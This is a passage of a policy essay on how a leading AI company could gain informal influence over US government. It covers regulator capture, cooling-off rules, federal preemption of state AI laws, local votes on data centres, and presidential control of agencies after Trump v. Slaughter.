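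A company whose models the government tests can influence its regulator without lying. It can choose which version to hand over, leave too little time for thorough tests, or explain an odd result in a way that nobody outside the company can challenge. Competition limits this for now, because evaluators can compare similar models from several companies and rivals have a strong incentive to point out misleading claims. If one company were far ahead, nobody else would have a comparable model, and the government would know little about the technology beyond what that company chose to reveal.

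Researchers have just begun to study how AI companies use such advantages. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, or influencing which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine the management of information. Most of the experts worried that the result would be weak regulation or none. The study recorded their suspicions and did not test whether any of these methods had changed a policy.

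A newer study measured one small part of the process and did not find the pattern this theory might predict, in which companies submit more technical evidence than others do. Federal agencies usually invite written comments before they make a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

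Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That seems right but only mildly reassuring. Citations measure the use of public evidence, and a company's real advantage is what it knows and hasn't published. The trade associations that cited so many laws and government documents often represent the same companies. Tran and colleagues also did not study private meetings, and companies have much less reason to write a persuasive public comment if they can call a senior official.

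### Insiders and cooling-off rules

The usual defence of hiring from AI companies is that the government cannot oversee AI without people who have built it. Someone who has trained a large model knows which records to ask for and can tell when a reassuring test result means little. Few such people work outside the companies, which can pay them many times a federal salary. Without such hires, officials may have to take a company's word for everything. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, notes that regulators who lack expertise turn to the regulated industry for guidance, so keeping insiders out could make an agency easier to capture.

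Dickinson proposes writing few laws specific to AI and letting courts apply general ones, such as those on fraud and negligence. This would give companies fewer rules to shape, but courts usually act after the harm, and the developer would still hold most of the evidence about what went wrong. Ball would have the government license several competing private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. The private bodies could pay enough to attract good people, but they would have to compete for developers' business, and developers would favor lenient certifiers. Ball includes safeguards against this, but a dominant company would be every certifier's most important client and could probably get around the safeguards.

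Cooling-off rules restrict what officials may do after they leave government. Former federal officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they handled in office. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year, and former senators may not lobby Congress for two years. A company can still hire an official the day after they resign and get their advice behind the scenes. Presidents can add stricter rules by executive order, but a later order can remove them. Trump cancelled his own five-year lobbying ban on his last day in office in 2021, and cancelled Biden's rules on his first day back in 2025.

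The rules seem to affect behaviour at least a little. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao examined federal payroll records around the salary level at which the one-year restriction begins. Unusually many officials earned just below that level, which suggests that some gave up pay to avoid the restriction. A longer restriction would probably deter more favours to future employers, but it would also discourage some of the engineers a testing centre most needs from joining.

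Cooling-off rules therefore only partly address the danger with the best evidence, which is that officials will favour a future employer. They do nothing about the outlook or investments that people bring into government. The existing ban on officials working on matters that affect their own finances would be a fairly strong safeguard if presidents did not waive it so freely.

Permanent technical staff would make the government less dependent on company knowledge. A legal right to see models and test records before release would also help, because evaluators would not have to rely on a company's goodwill. These measures would be easiest to adopt while several leading companies have similarly advanced AI. Former employees of different companies can then check one another's claims, and no single company's cooperation is so valuable that the government hesitates to make demands of it.

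## State AI laws and federal attempts to override them

A company with great influence in Washington would still have to obey state law. States can regulate almost any business operating within their borders unless federal law stops them. An AI company that sells the same model everywhere has to follow every state's rules.

This makes the states expensive to capture. Between them they have fifty governors and 99 legislative chambers. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of stopping an unwelcome bill in any one state, and the result in one state has no effect on the others. Its chance of stopping such bills in all fifty is only about 8%:

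0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

Real companies would have somewhat better odds, because one national campaign can affect many states. A company could also stop selling in a small state that passed a strict law, but it could hardly give up California, Texas or New York. On the same assumptions, its chance of winning in all ten of the largest states is about 60%, and it would have to do so again every year. It would also have to keep winning over new lawmakers. In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in at least 11 state chambers that they had not controlled before (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

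Congress could remove this burden with a single act. A broad preemption statute, a federal law that overrides state law, could cancel existing state AI laws and stop states from passing new ones. The federal government's many veto points would then help the company, because any of them could block the statute's repeal.

State law limits a dominant AI company's power only in some areas. States have no say over defence contracts, export controls or tariffs, so a company could gain a great deal of power over those while California kept regulating its models. But informal rule requires the company to settle all the government decisions that matter to it, and it could not do that while large states could still pass AI laws it opposed.

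### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties superior to state law. A statute can displace state law in different ways:

- Express preemption: the statute says which state laws it displaces.
- Implied preemption: the statute does not say so, but a court finds that the state law cannot stand alongside it. A company may be unable to obey both, or the state law may obstruct what Congress was trying to do. Sometimes federal rules cover a subject so fully that they leave the states no room.
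- Floor preemption: the statute displaces weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones standing. The federal minimum wage works much like this, since states may set a higher one.

Unlike a floor, a federal ceiling stops states from setting stricter rules than federal law. A company that wants to escape California's rules needs a ceiling.

An executive order cannot void a state law because it is an instruction from the president to federal officials, not a statute or treaty. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the Court held that the president could not create a binding rule for the states by himself. A president can order the Justice Department to sue a state, but the suit succeeds only if a judge finds that the Constitution or an existing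 federal law overrides the state's law. A president can withhold federal money from a state only as far as Congress has allowed.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

The first serious attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

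The opposition was less united than the vote suggests. Senators had been negotiating a shorter moratorium with exemptions, and when that deal collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. Still, the measure failed in a Republican-controlled Congress despite support from the White House and much of the technology industry.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. In November Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty sets of rules. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed the idea, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had helped lead the fight against the moratorium, suggested that industry lobbying had brought it back. An attempt to put preemption into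 the annual defence bill also failed.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any money left over from a $42 billion federal broadband programme once the networks are paid for. The White House said it would not target laws that combat fraud or protect consumers and children.

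Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections to this order and later federal actions. Butler is right about the law, but an order can still influence a state that does not want to pay for a lawsuit or lose a grant.

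The order seems to have failed as a general deterrent. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). By mid-June the White House had given no sign of withholding money.

### Turning an order into a statute

Republicans disagreed about how far federal law should override state AI laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A competing bill from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, would set minimum protections that states could exceed, and would displace state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to the law firm analysis *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*.

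On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal, a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the laws that Trahan's office expected the override to apply to, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover only the most advanced models.

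DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that two Democrats besides Trahan backed the draft, but that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Brad Carson of Public First, who is open to a comprehensive federal law, said this one would turn the minimum standards now set by state law into a federal maximum.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was so sweeping. This view is reasonable, since a three-year ban on all state laws about development would also block laws on risks that the draft did not address, and AI can change a lot in that time.

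The December order had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law already displaces state AI laws. On 1 July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reports that the statement relies on implied preemption, under which Colorado's AI Act and similar laws would give way wherever they conflicted with a federal scheme of regulation.

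That argument looks weak because Congress has not passed a regulatory scheme for AI, and the general federal ban on deceptive practices has coexisted with state consumer protection laws for decades. Judges also need not accept a policy statement, which only announces how an agency reads the law. But a company could quote the statement in a lawsuit, and a nervous state legislator might take it seriously.

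### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier models. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and control over their own purchasing.

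Unlike the moratorium, the FRONTIER Act would put federal duties in place of the state ones:

- Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks.
- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
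- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it would have to let a federally licensed outside body assess its safeguards continuously.
- The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time.

This exchange could attract a company seeking informal rule, even though the federal duties are heavier than those in most state laws. One new Commerce Department official, appointed by the commerce secretary, would write the rules and license the outside assessors. A company that captured that office would have much less to fear from the states. The July bill partly guards against this by letting any state attorney general who opts in enforce the federal requirements in court. A captured regulator could still write weak rules, but it could not stop states from enforcing the rules that existed.

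On 19 November, after the Democrats won the midterms, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This removes most of what a company would gain from the bill, because California and New York could keep their laws and pass stricter ones.

A federal minimum standard can be hard to apply. If federal law required a yearly audit and a state required none but gave companies much less time to report accidents, it would be unclear which law protected people more. Judges would probably have to compare the laws duty by duty. Companies could use this uncertainty to challenge state laws for years.

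None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Cruz, Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. They had not published its text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) came out. All unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

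From then on, a ceiling will need Democratic votes in both chambers, and a floor will need Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber. Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that overriding the states would take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The election has made his argument stronger. If Congress and the president cannot agree, state laws stay in force. The veto points that usually help companies therefore hurt them here.

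### Colorado's retreat

Colorado backed down on its 2024 AI Act without losing in court. The act was the first broad American law on AI. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and required developers and the businesses using the systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it.

On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires businesses to tell people about their use of AI. EPIC said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The FTC's proposed statement therefore targeted a kind of law that Colorado had already replaced.

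This seems to be the clearest case of the federal campaign coinciding with a result that AI companies wanted, but the lawsuits were probably not the main cause. Polis had publicly expressed doubts about the 2024 law when he signed it. Months before Trump's order, legislators had postponed its start from February to June 2026 after businesses complained about the cost. The lawsuits and the threat to broadband money gave opponents in Colorado another argument and made it riskier to wait. It is unclear how much difference they made, because the state was already reconsidering the law.

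xAI was only partly responsible for Colorado weakening its law. The law applied to banks, hospitals, landlords and ordinary employers, many of which opposed it for their own reasons. ABC News reported that governors elsewhere had also vetoed or derailed broad AI bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias. Colorado's example suggests that an AI company may not need to win in court, because a state whose law already has many local critics may weaken it to avoid an expensive case with an uncertain result.

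### The states that went ahead

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The industry had already benefited when Newsom vetoed a tougher bill a year before he signed SB 53.

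New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's executive order, despite Washington's threat. She had first negotiated a weaker version that was closer to SB 53, the one that Leading the Future supported. Companies got part of what they wanted through ordinary bargaining, but they did not prevent the law.

Illinois went further in 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315 with almost unanimous support from both parties. The bill adds a requirement that an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own safety policies. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press "we're pretty independent" when asked about Trump's threat.

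The difference between these states and Colorado probably has more to do with whom their laws cover than with political courage. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose their main duties on a handful of very rich companies, so few local businesses have reason to fight those laws. Colorado's law gave businesses across the state a reason to oppose it. Federal officials objected to both kinds of law, but they had far more local allies in Colorado.

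### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American AI companies and help China. The strongest version of this argument is about small firms. Reading a law, hiring a lawyer and keeping records cost a small company about as much as a large one. If complying with one state's law costs $200,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a firm with sales of $2 million, but 0.001% for a firm with sales of $20 billion. Several different laws could drive small firms out of business and leave the market to the largest ones, which would make a dominant AI company more likely.

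This is a good argument against laws like Colorado's first one, which covered many modest-sized businesses, but it gives little support to the federal bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override state duties that apply only to developers of frontier models, and almost no small firm can afford to train one. It would leave in place state laws on using AI, the ones a small firm is most likely to encounter. The June draft would have helped small developers somewhat more by overriding California's training data law, but it too left rules on use to the states.

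A second argument for overriding state laws is that a large state can in effect make rules for people who cannot vote there. Training a separate model for each state would be far too expensive, so a developer will usually build one that satisfies the strictest large state, and people in Ohio get a model built to California's rules. This is a real problem, and Congress is the right body to deal with it. But it would justify a strict national law as much as a lenient one, and it does not justify cancelling state laws before national ones exist.

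Companies could also ask judges to strike down state AI laws for burdening interstate commerce, without waiting for Congress, but they would have trouble winning. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms it affects are in other states.

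So far the frontier safety laws are also less of a patchwork than their critics suggest. The Illinois bill borrowed from the laws that California and New York had passed the year before. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on making companies adopt and publish safety frameworks. A company could satisfy most of these requirements with one set of documents. State AI laws could become more of a patchwork if many more states legislate, particularly on how employers, schools and doctors use AI, where the laws already differ much more.

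### Are the states easier to capture?

American history gives little support to the common assumption among defenders of state power that state governments are more independent of companies than Congress is. The Southern Pacific railroad had far more power over California's government, and the Anaconda copper company over Montana's, than either ever had in Washington. Many state legislators work part time, have few staff and earn little. State races are also cheap enough for a super PAC's spending to affect the result.

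*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from reports from 18 states whose governments had set up committees on AI. The reports called for a balance between benefits and risks, but they emphasized the benefits more and often treated the risks briefly and vaguely. States often set up such committees because they lack the technical knowledge and resources to make AI policy themselves.

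This does not show that companies influenced the reports, since officials may simply hope that AI will improve their services and bring jobs. The same paper cites research that found states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But inexperienced officials with high hopes for a technology are easier to persuade, and the companies employ most of the experts.

States also compete with each other for investment. When Amazon invited bids for a second headquarters in 2017, 238 cities and regions across North America applied, and many offered large tax breaks. States compete for data centres in a similar way, by exempting the equipment from sales tax. An AI company could threaten to build its next site in whichever state had the most favourable laws.

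A company's threat to leave a state works much better against taxes than against safety rules. A company can avoid Illinois's taxes on data centres by building in Indiana, but it cannot avoid Illinois's rules on AI models while it has customers in Illinois. To put pressure on the state over those rules, it would have to threaten to stop selling there, and if it did stop, it would lose its customers there to a competitor. A dominant company could make this threat more credibly because its customers would have no adequate substitute. They would press their legislators to give in, much as Montana's workers and businesses did when Amalgamated Copper closed its mines.

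Capturing a few states would not be enough for a company to avoid regulation. If it controlled Nevada's legislature, it would still have to follow New York's laws. The strictest large state matters most, so California is the most important state to watch. Its government has mixed incentives. It has passed some of the strongest AI laws in the country, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, and its budget depends heavily on income taxes from rich residents.

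### Local votes on data centres

An AI company also has to deal with towns and counties, because AI models run in data centres, which need land, water and electricity. On 3 November 2026, the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. It lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a proposal for extra review of large developments. Bonatesta lists five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the measures voters approved. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, refused four times to rezone land for data centres. Voters had also favoured limits in all six local measures earlier in the year.

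Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs and local control among voters' main concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also describes anger about pollution and years of work by Black environmental organisers. Few of these voters were trying to limit an AI company's power over government, but they showed that promises of investment do not always win local consent. A state government may welcome a data centre for its economic benefits while nearby residents worry about their electricity bills.

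Opposition is less widespread than the 40 wins suggest. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio, and nine of the 40 wins were on non-binding questions. Opponents also tend to collect signatures where they already have support, so these places are not typical of the country. A company that loses a vote in one town can often build in another, but each refusal delays it, and suitable sites with enough electricity are scarce.

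Local governments are also legally weaker than states. The Constitution protects the states' existence and many of their powers, but towns and counties get both from the state, and its legislature can usually take them away. If local bans began to hold up projects that a governor wanted, the companies could ask the legislature to override the bans, which would require winning one vote in the state capital instead of dozens in small towns.

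## Presidential control of regulators and pressure on companies

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a president may fire the heads of most independent agencies. Congress had tried to make these regulators, which include the FTC, partly independent of the president. A company that once had to win over several commissioners at each agency may now need to win over only the president.

### The end of protected commissioners

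Five commissioners are meant to run the FTC. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. Under the 1914 law that created the commission, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt tried to fire one over ideological differences. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, reasoning that the commission's work was more like a court's or a legislature's than the president's.

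Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the administration gave Slaughter no reason except that keeping her was inconsistent with its priorities. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld her firing 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC now enforces some 80 statutes, which is executive work. He argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the voters. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong".

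A president can now fire any FTC commissioner for any reason and leave the other party's seats empty, as Trump has done. Every future president will have this power too, a point Smith (2026) makes in the ruling's favour in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The decision exposes the heads of most independent regulatory agencies, not just the FTC, to removal at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Court had already issued emergency orders letting Trump dismiss members of the boards that handle labour disputes, civil service complaints and product safety (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, which is hostile to the ruling, also lists the regulators of banking, the stock market, communications and campaign finance among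 the agencies affected. AI companies deal with several of these regulators. They need the stock market regulator when they sell shares, and their executives fund super PACs that the campaign finance regulator oversees.

The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, keep her job while lower courts decide whether Trump could fire her. The immediate, narrow ground was that the administration had not let Cook argue her case, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. But the Court also accepted that Congress may protect the Fed's governors from being fired, because regulators of money have a long history of independence. According to Jones Day (2026), the justices left open how much other executive power the Fed may use while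 its governors have this protection.

### How many people a company must persuade

Suppose a company wants a favourable decision from each of five agencies: the FTC and the regulators of the stock market, communications, the electricity grid and labour relations. Previously, it needed three of five votes at each agency, or 15 people in total. Now it may need to persuade only the president, who can fire commissioners who disagree.

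Having one person to persuade does not always help the company. Suppose it has a 30% chance of persuading any one official, and each makes up their own mind. Its chance of persuading at least three of five commissioners is about 16%:

10(0.3³)(0.7²) + 5(0.3⁴)(0.7) + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

Its prospects at all five agencies then look like this:

| Result | Five separate commissions | One president |
| --- | --- | --- |
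| The company wins at every agency | about 0.01% | 30% |
| The company loses at every agency | about 41% | 70% |

With one president deciding, both complete victory and complete defeat become more likely.

The example exaggerates the change. Commissioners from the same party often voted together, and presidents already chose each agency's chair. Firing commissioners is also more effective for stopping an agency than for directing it, because the Senate must confirm any replacement. A president who fired enough commissioners could leave an agency unable to act. That would help a company under investigation, but not one that wanted a new rule.

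Independence from the president didn't protect regulators from company influence, either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first independent federal regulator. He thought the railroads could use it as a barrier between themselves and the public. Few voters follow such agencies, which makes it easier for an industry to capture one quietly. Roberts has a point that voters can at least blame a president who controls an agency.

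The ruling also makes a company's influence over regulators less durable, because a new president can remove all the FTC's commissioners on the first day. Before the ruling, the five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms and a seat came open about every 17 months, so commissioners friendly to a company could stay for years under a president hostile to it.

### Elon Musk as a test

By concentrating power in the president, these changes could help a company, which would need to win over only one person to gain the support of the whole executive branch. But the president could then break the company, and its rivals could lobby him too.

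Musk is the best American test of both predictions, though his time in government came before the ruling. He spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump, which was only about a thousandth of his fortune at the time. Within weeks of the inauguration, he gained influence over the federal agencies through DOGE, without a Senate vote on his appointment. No company could have gained that much by lobbying agencies one at a time, so the first prediction was right about how fast and how widely influence can spread.

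Musk's companies did well while he was in government, although it is hard to say how much he had to do with it. Besides the stalled investigations, SpaceX won about $5.9 billion of military launch contracts in April 2025, the largest share of any company, but it was already the leading American launch company and might well have won them anyway. In June the Commerce Department dropped the federal broadband programme's preference for fibre-optic cable, which opened more of the money to satellite services such as SpaceX's Starlink. The department had been reviewing the programme since March, and many Republicans had long wanted the change.

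Musk did much worse when he and Trump openly disagreed. In April 2025 he called for zero tariffs between the United States and Europe, but Trump kept them. In June he campaigned against Trump's budget bill, which Congress passed and Trump signed on 4 July. The law ended the $7,500 tax credit for buyers of new electric cars and the fines that had led other carmakers to buy emissions credits from Tesla. Musk's clearest win came in December 2024, when Trump sided with him against many of Trump's own supporters over visas for skilled foreign workers. But in September 2025, after the two had fallen out, Trump put a $100,000 fee on new visas of this kind.

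Trump and Musk fell out within a week of Musk leaving the government on 30 May 2025. The day after he left, Trump withdrew the nomination of Jared Isaacman, Musk's ally, to lead NASA, one of SpaceX's biggest customers. On 5 June the two men attacked each other online, and Trump threatened the government contracts of Musk's companies. Tesla's shares fell 14% that day, which cut its market value by about $150 billion, roughly 600 times what Musk had spent on the 2024 elections.

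But Trump carried out none of his larger threats against Musk's companies, partly because the government relied on SpaceX. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract five weeks after the quarrel. In November, after he and Musk had largely made up, Trump nominated Isaacman again.

The second prediction was right about Musk's place in government, which he lost within days, but mostly wrong about his businesses. His record in open disagreements suggests that he was using Trump's power with Trump's permission. If the president opposed a company in his position, it would fail the test of getting its way against opposition.

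### The president's levers

A president can help or hurt a technology company in many ways without a new law. Trump and his officials have used at least these five:

- Export licences. In April 2025 the administration began to require a licence for sales to China of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for that market. In July, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia said it would get the licences. In August it agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue.
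- Tariff relief. On 11 April 2025 Trump exempted computers, smartphones and chips from his new tariffs, which spared AI companies the duty on much of their equipment. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind those tariffs did not authorise them, but other trade laws still let a president impose duties and grant exemptions.
- Equity stakes. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that the head of the chipmaker Intel resign. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of the company in return for $8.9 billion, most of it grant money it was already due to receive. Its chief executive kept his job.
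- Merger approval. In June 2025 the Justice Department settled its lawsuit against the purchase of Juniper Networks by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes servers for AI, shortly before trial. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official whom the department then fired, said that well-connected lobbyists had swayed the outcome. The department rejected his account.
- Investigations. The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law.

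Government contracts are another lever, as the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in early 2026 showed.

Nvidia's case fits both predictions. Huang persuaded one man and regained a large market, and then his company had to pay for it. The Hewlett Packard case, if Alford is right, is better evidence for the first prediction, because the company got its merger on easier terms than career officials wanted. The Intel case supports the second. No company in the five cases forced the president to do something he opposed.

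Only the last lever depends much on *Slaughter*, because the Commerce and Justice departments have always answered to the president. No public evidence shows that Trump ordered the FTC subpoenas, and the agency had ordinary reasons to investigate. But a company can no longer easily tell an independent inquiry from a presidential warning. If it treats every inquiry as a warning, the president gains influence over it without giving an order.

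The administration has also been regulating AI by agreement, which gives the president more discretion than a statute would. The executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit models for review but gave officials no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such steps together amount to a licensing regime, although the order expressly states that it does not create one. That seems to describe the pressure on companies accurately, but under a real licensing law a company would know what it had to prove and could challenge a refusal.

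On 29 September the White House announced a second order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Vice President JD Vance presented this as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is not binding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Even so, on 3 December the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

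Musk's SpaceX is on that list eighteen months after Trump threatened its contracts. No court can enforce the promise, but all six companies have strong reasons to keep it because the president has many other ways to punish them. A president could also quietly excuse a favoured company from it.

### A regulator inside the Commerce Department

Three bills would replace this arrangement with law. Besides the FRONTIER Act, they are the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on 3 December 2026, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they give it different powers:

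| Bill | Who would test models | Main power over companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER | Licensed outside bodies | Emergency orders, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Licensed outside bodies | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, blocked releases and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

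The commerce secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so the president could overrule the regulator under any of these bills by firing the secretary or threatening to. This was already true before *Slaughter*, but the ruling took away the usual alternative, an independent commission with members from both parties. Congress would have trouble copying the Federal Reserve instead, because an AI regulator lacks the Fed's historical precedents. The Court first set the Fed apart in an earlier interim order, calling it "uniquely structured" and comparing it to the national banks of the early republic, according to Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

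The July version of the FRONTIER Act had too few protections. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the under secretary in charge. The president nominates every other under secretary of commerce, and the Senate confirms them, but the commerce secretary alone would choose this one. The official would make the rules and receive the passages that companies remove from their public reports. The official could also raise the threshold at which the law applies to a model but not lower it, and so could use this power only to cover fewer models.

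The bill also authorised no money for the office and gave it no special power to hire experts. The June draft had offered the federal testing centre $100 million a year and the freedom to pay technical staff above the normal federal scale. The essay predicted that the office would be unprepared and underpowered. Such an office would suit a company seeking influence. A Senate vote and a budget would be easy to add, and the sponsors may have planned to add them.

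Protecting the under secretary from being fired would be harder. The Court has let Congress shield some lower-ranking officials, but mainly those with limited duties and no role in making policy. An official who writes the rules for a whole industry probably doesn't qualify.

A stronger regulator could give more help to a company that controlled it and do more harm to one that the president disliked. Under MONITOR, officials could approve a favoured company's model in a week and leave its rival's waiting for months. Under SAFE, a limit on the growth of capabilities could keep the leading company ahead if officials enforced it more strictly against the others. The law should make favouritism hard to hide by setting the same tests for every company, fixed deadlines, published reasons and a right to go to court. Leaving the regulator weak would not remove the president's discretion, because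 he would still have the means of influence he uses now.

Companies have tried to influence the design. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop. Proposing a bill is ordinary lobbying, and so far it does not seem to have worked. Seven weeks later, members of Congress had put forward two bills stricter than the FRONTIER Act.

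### What the new Congress can check

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Mesa reported that they won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate the morning after the vote, about 255 of the 435 House seats. Their majorities will give them control of every committee, and so the power to call hearings and issue subpoenas.

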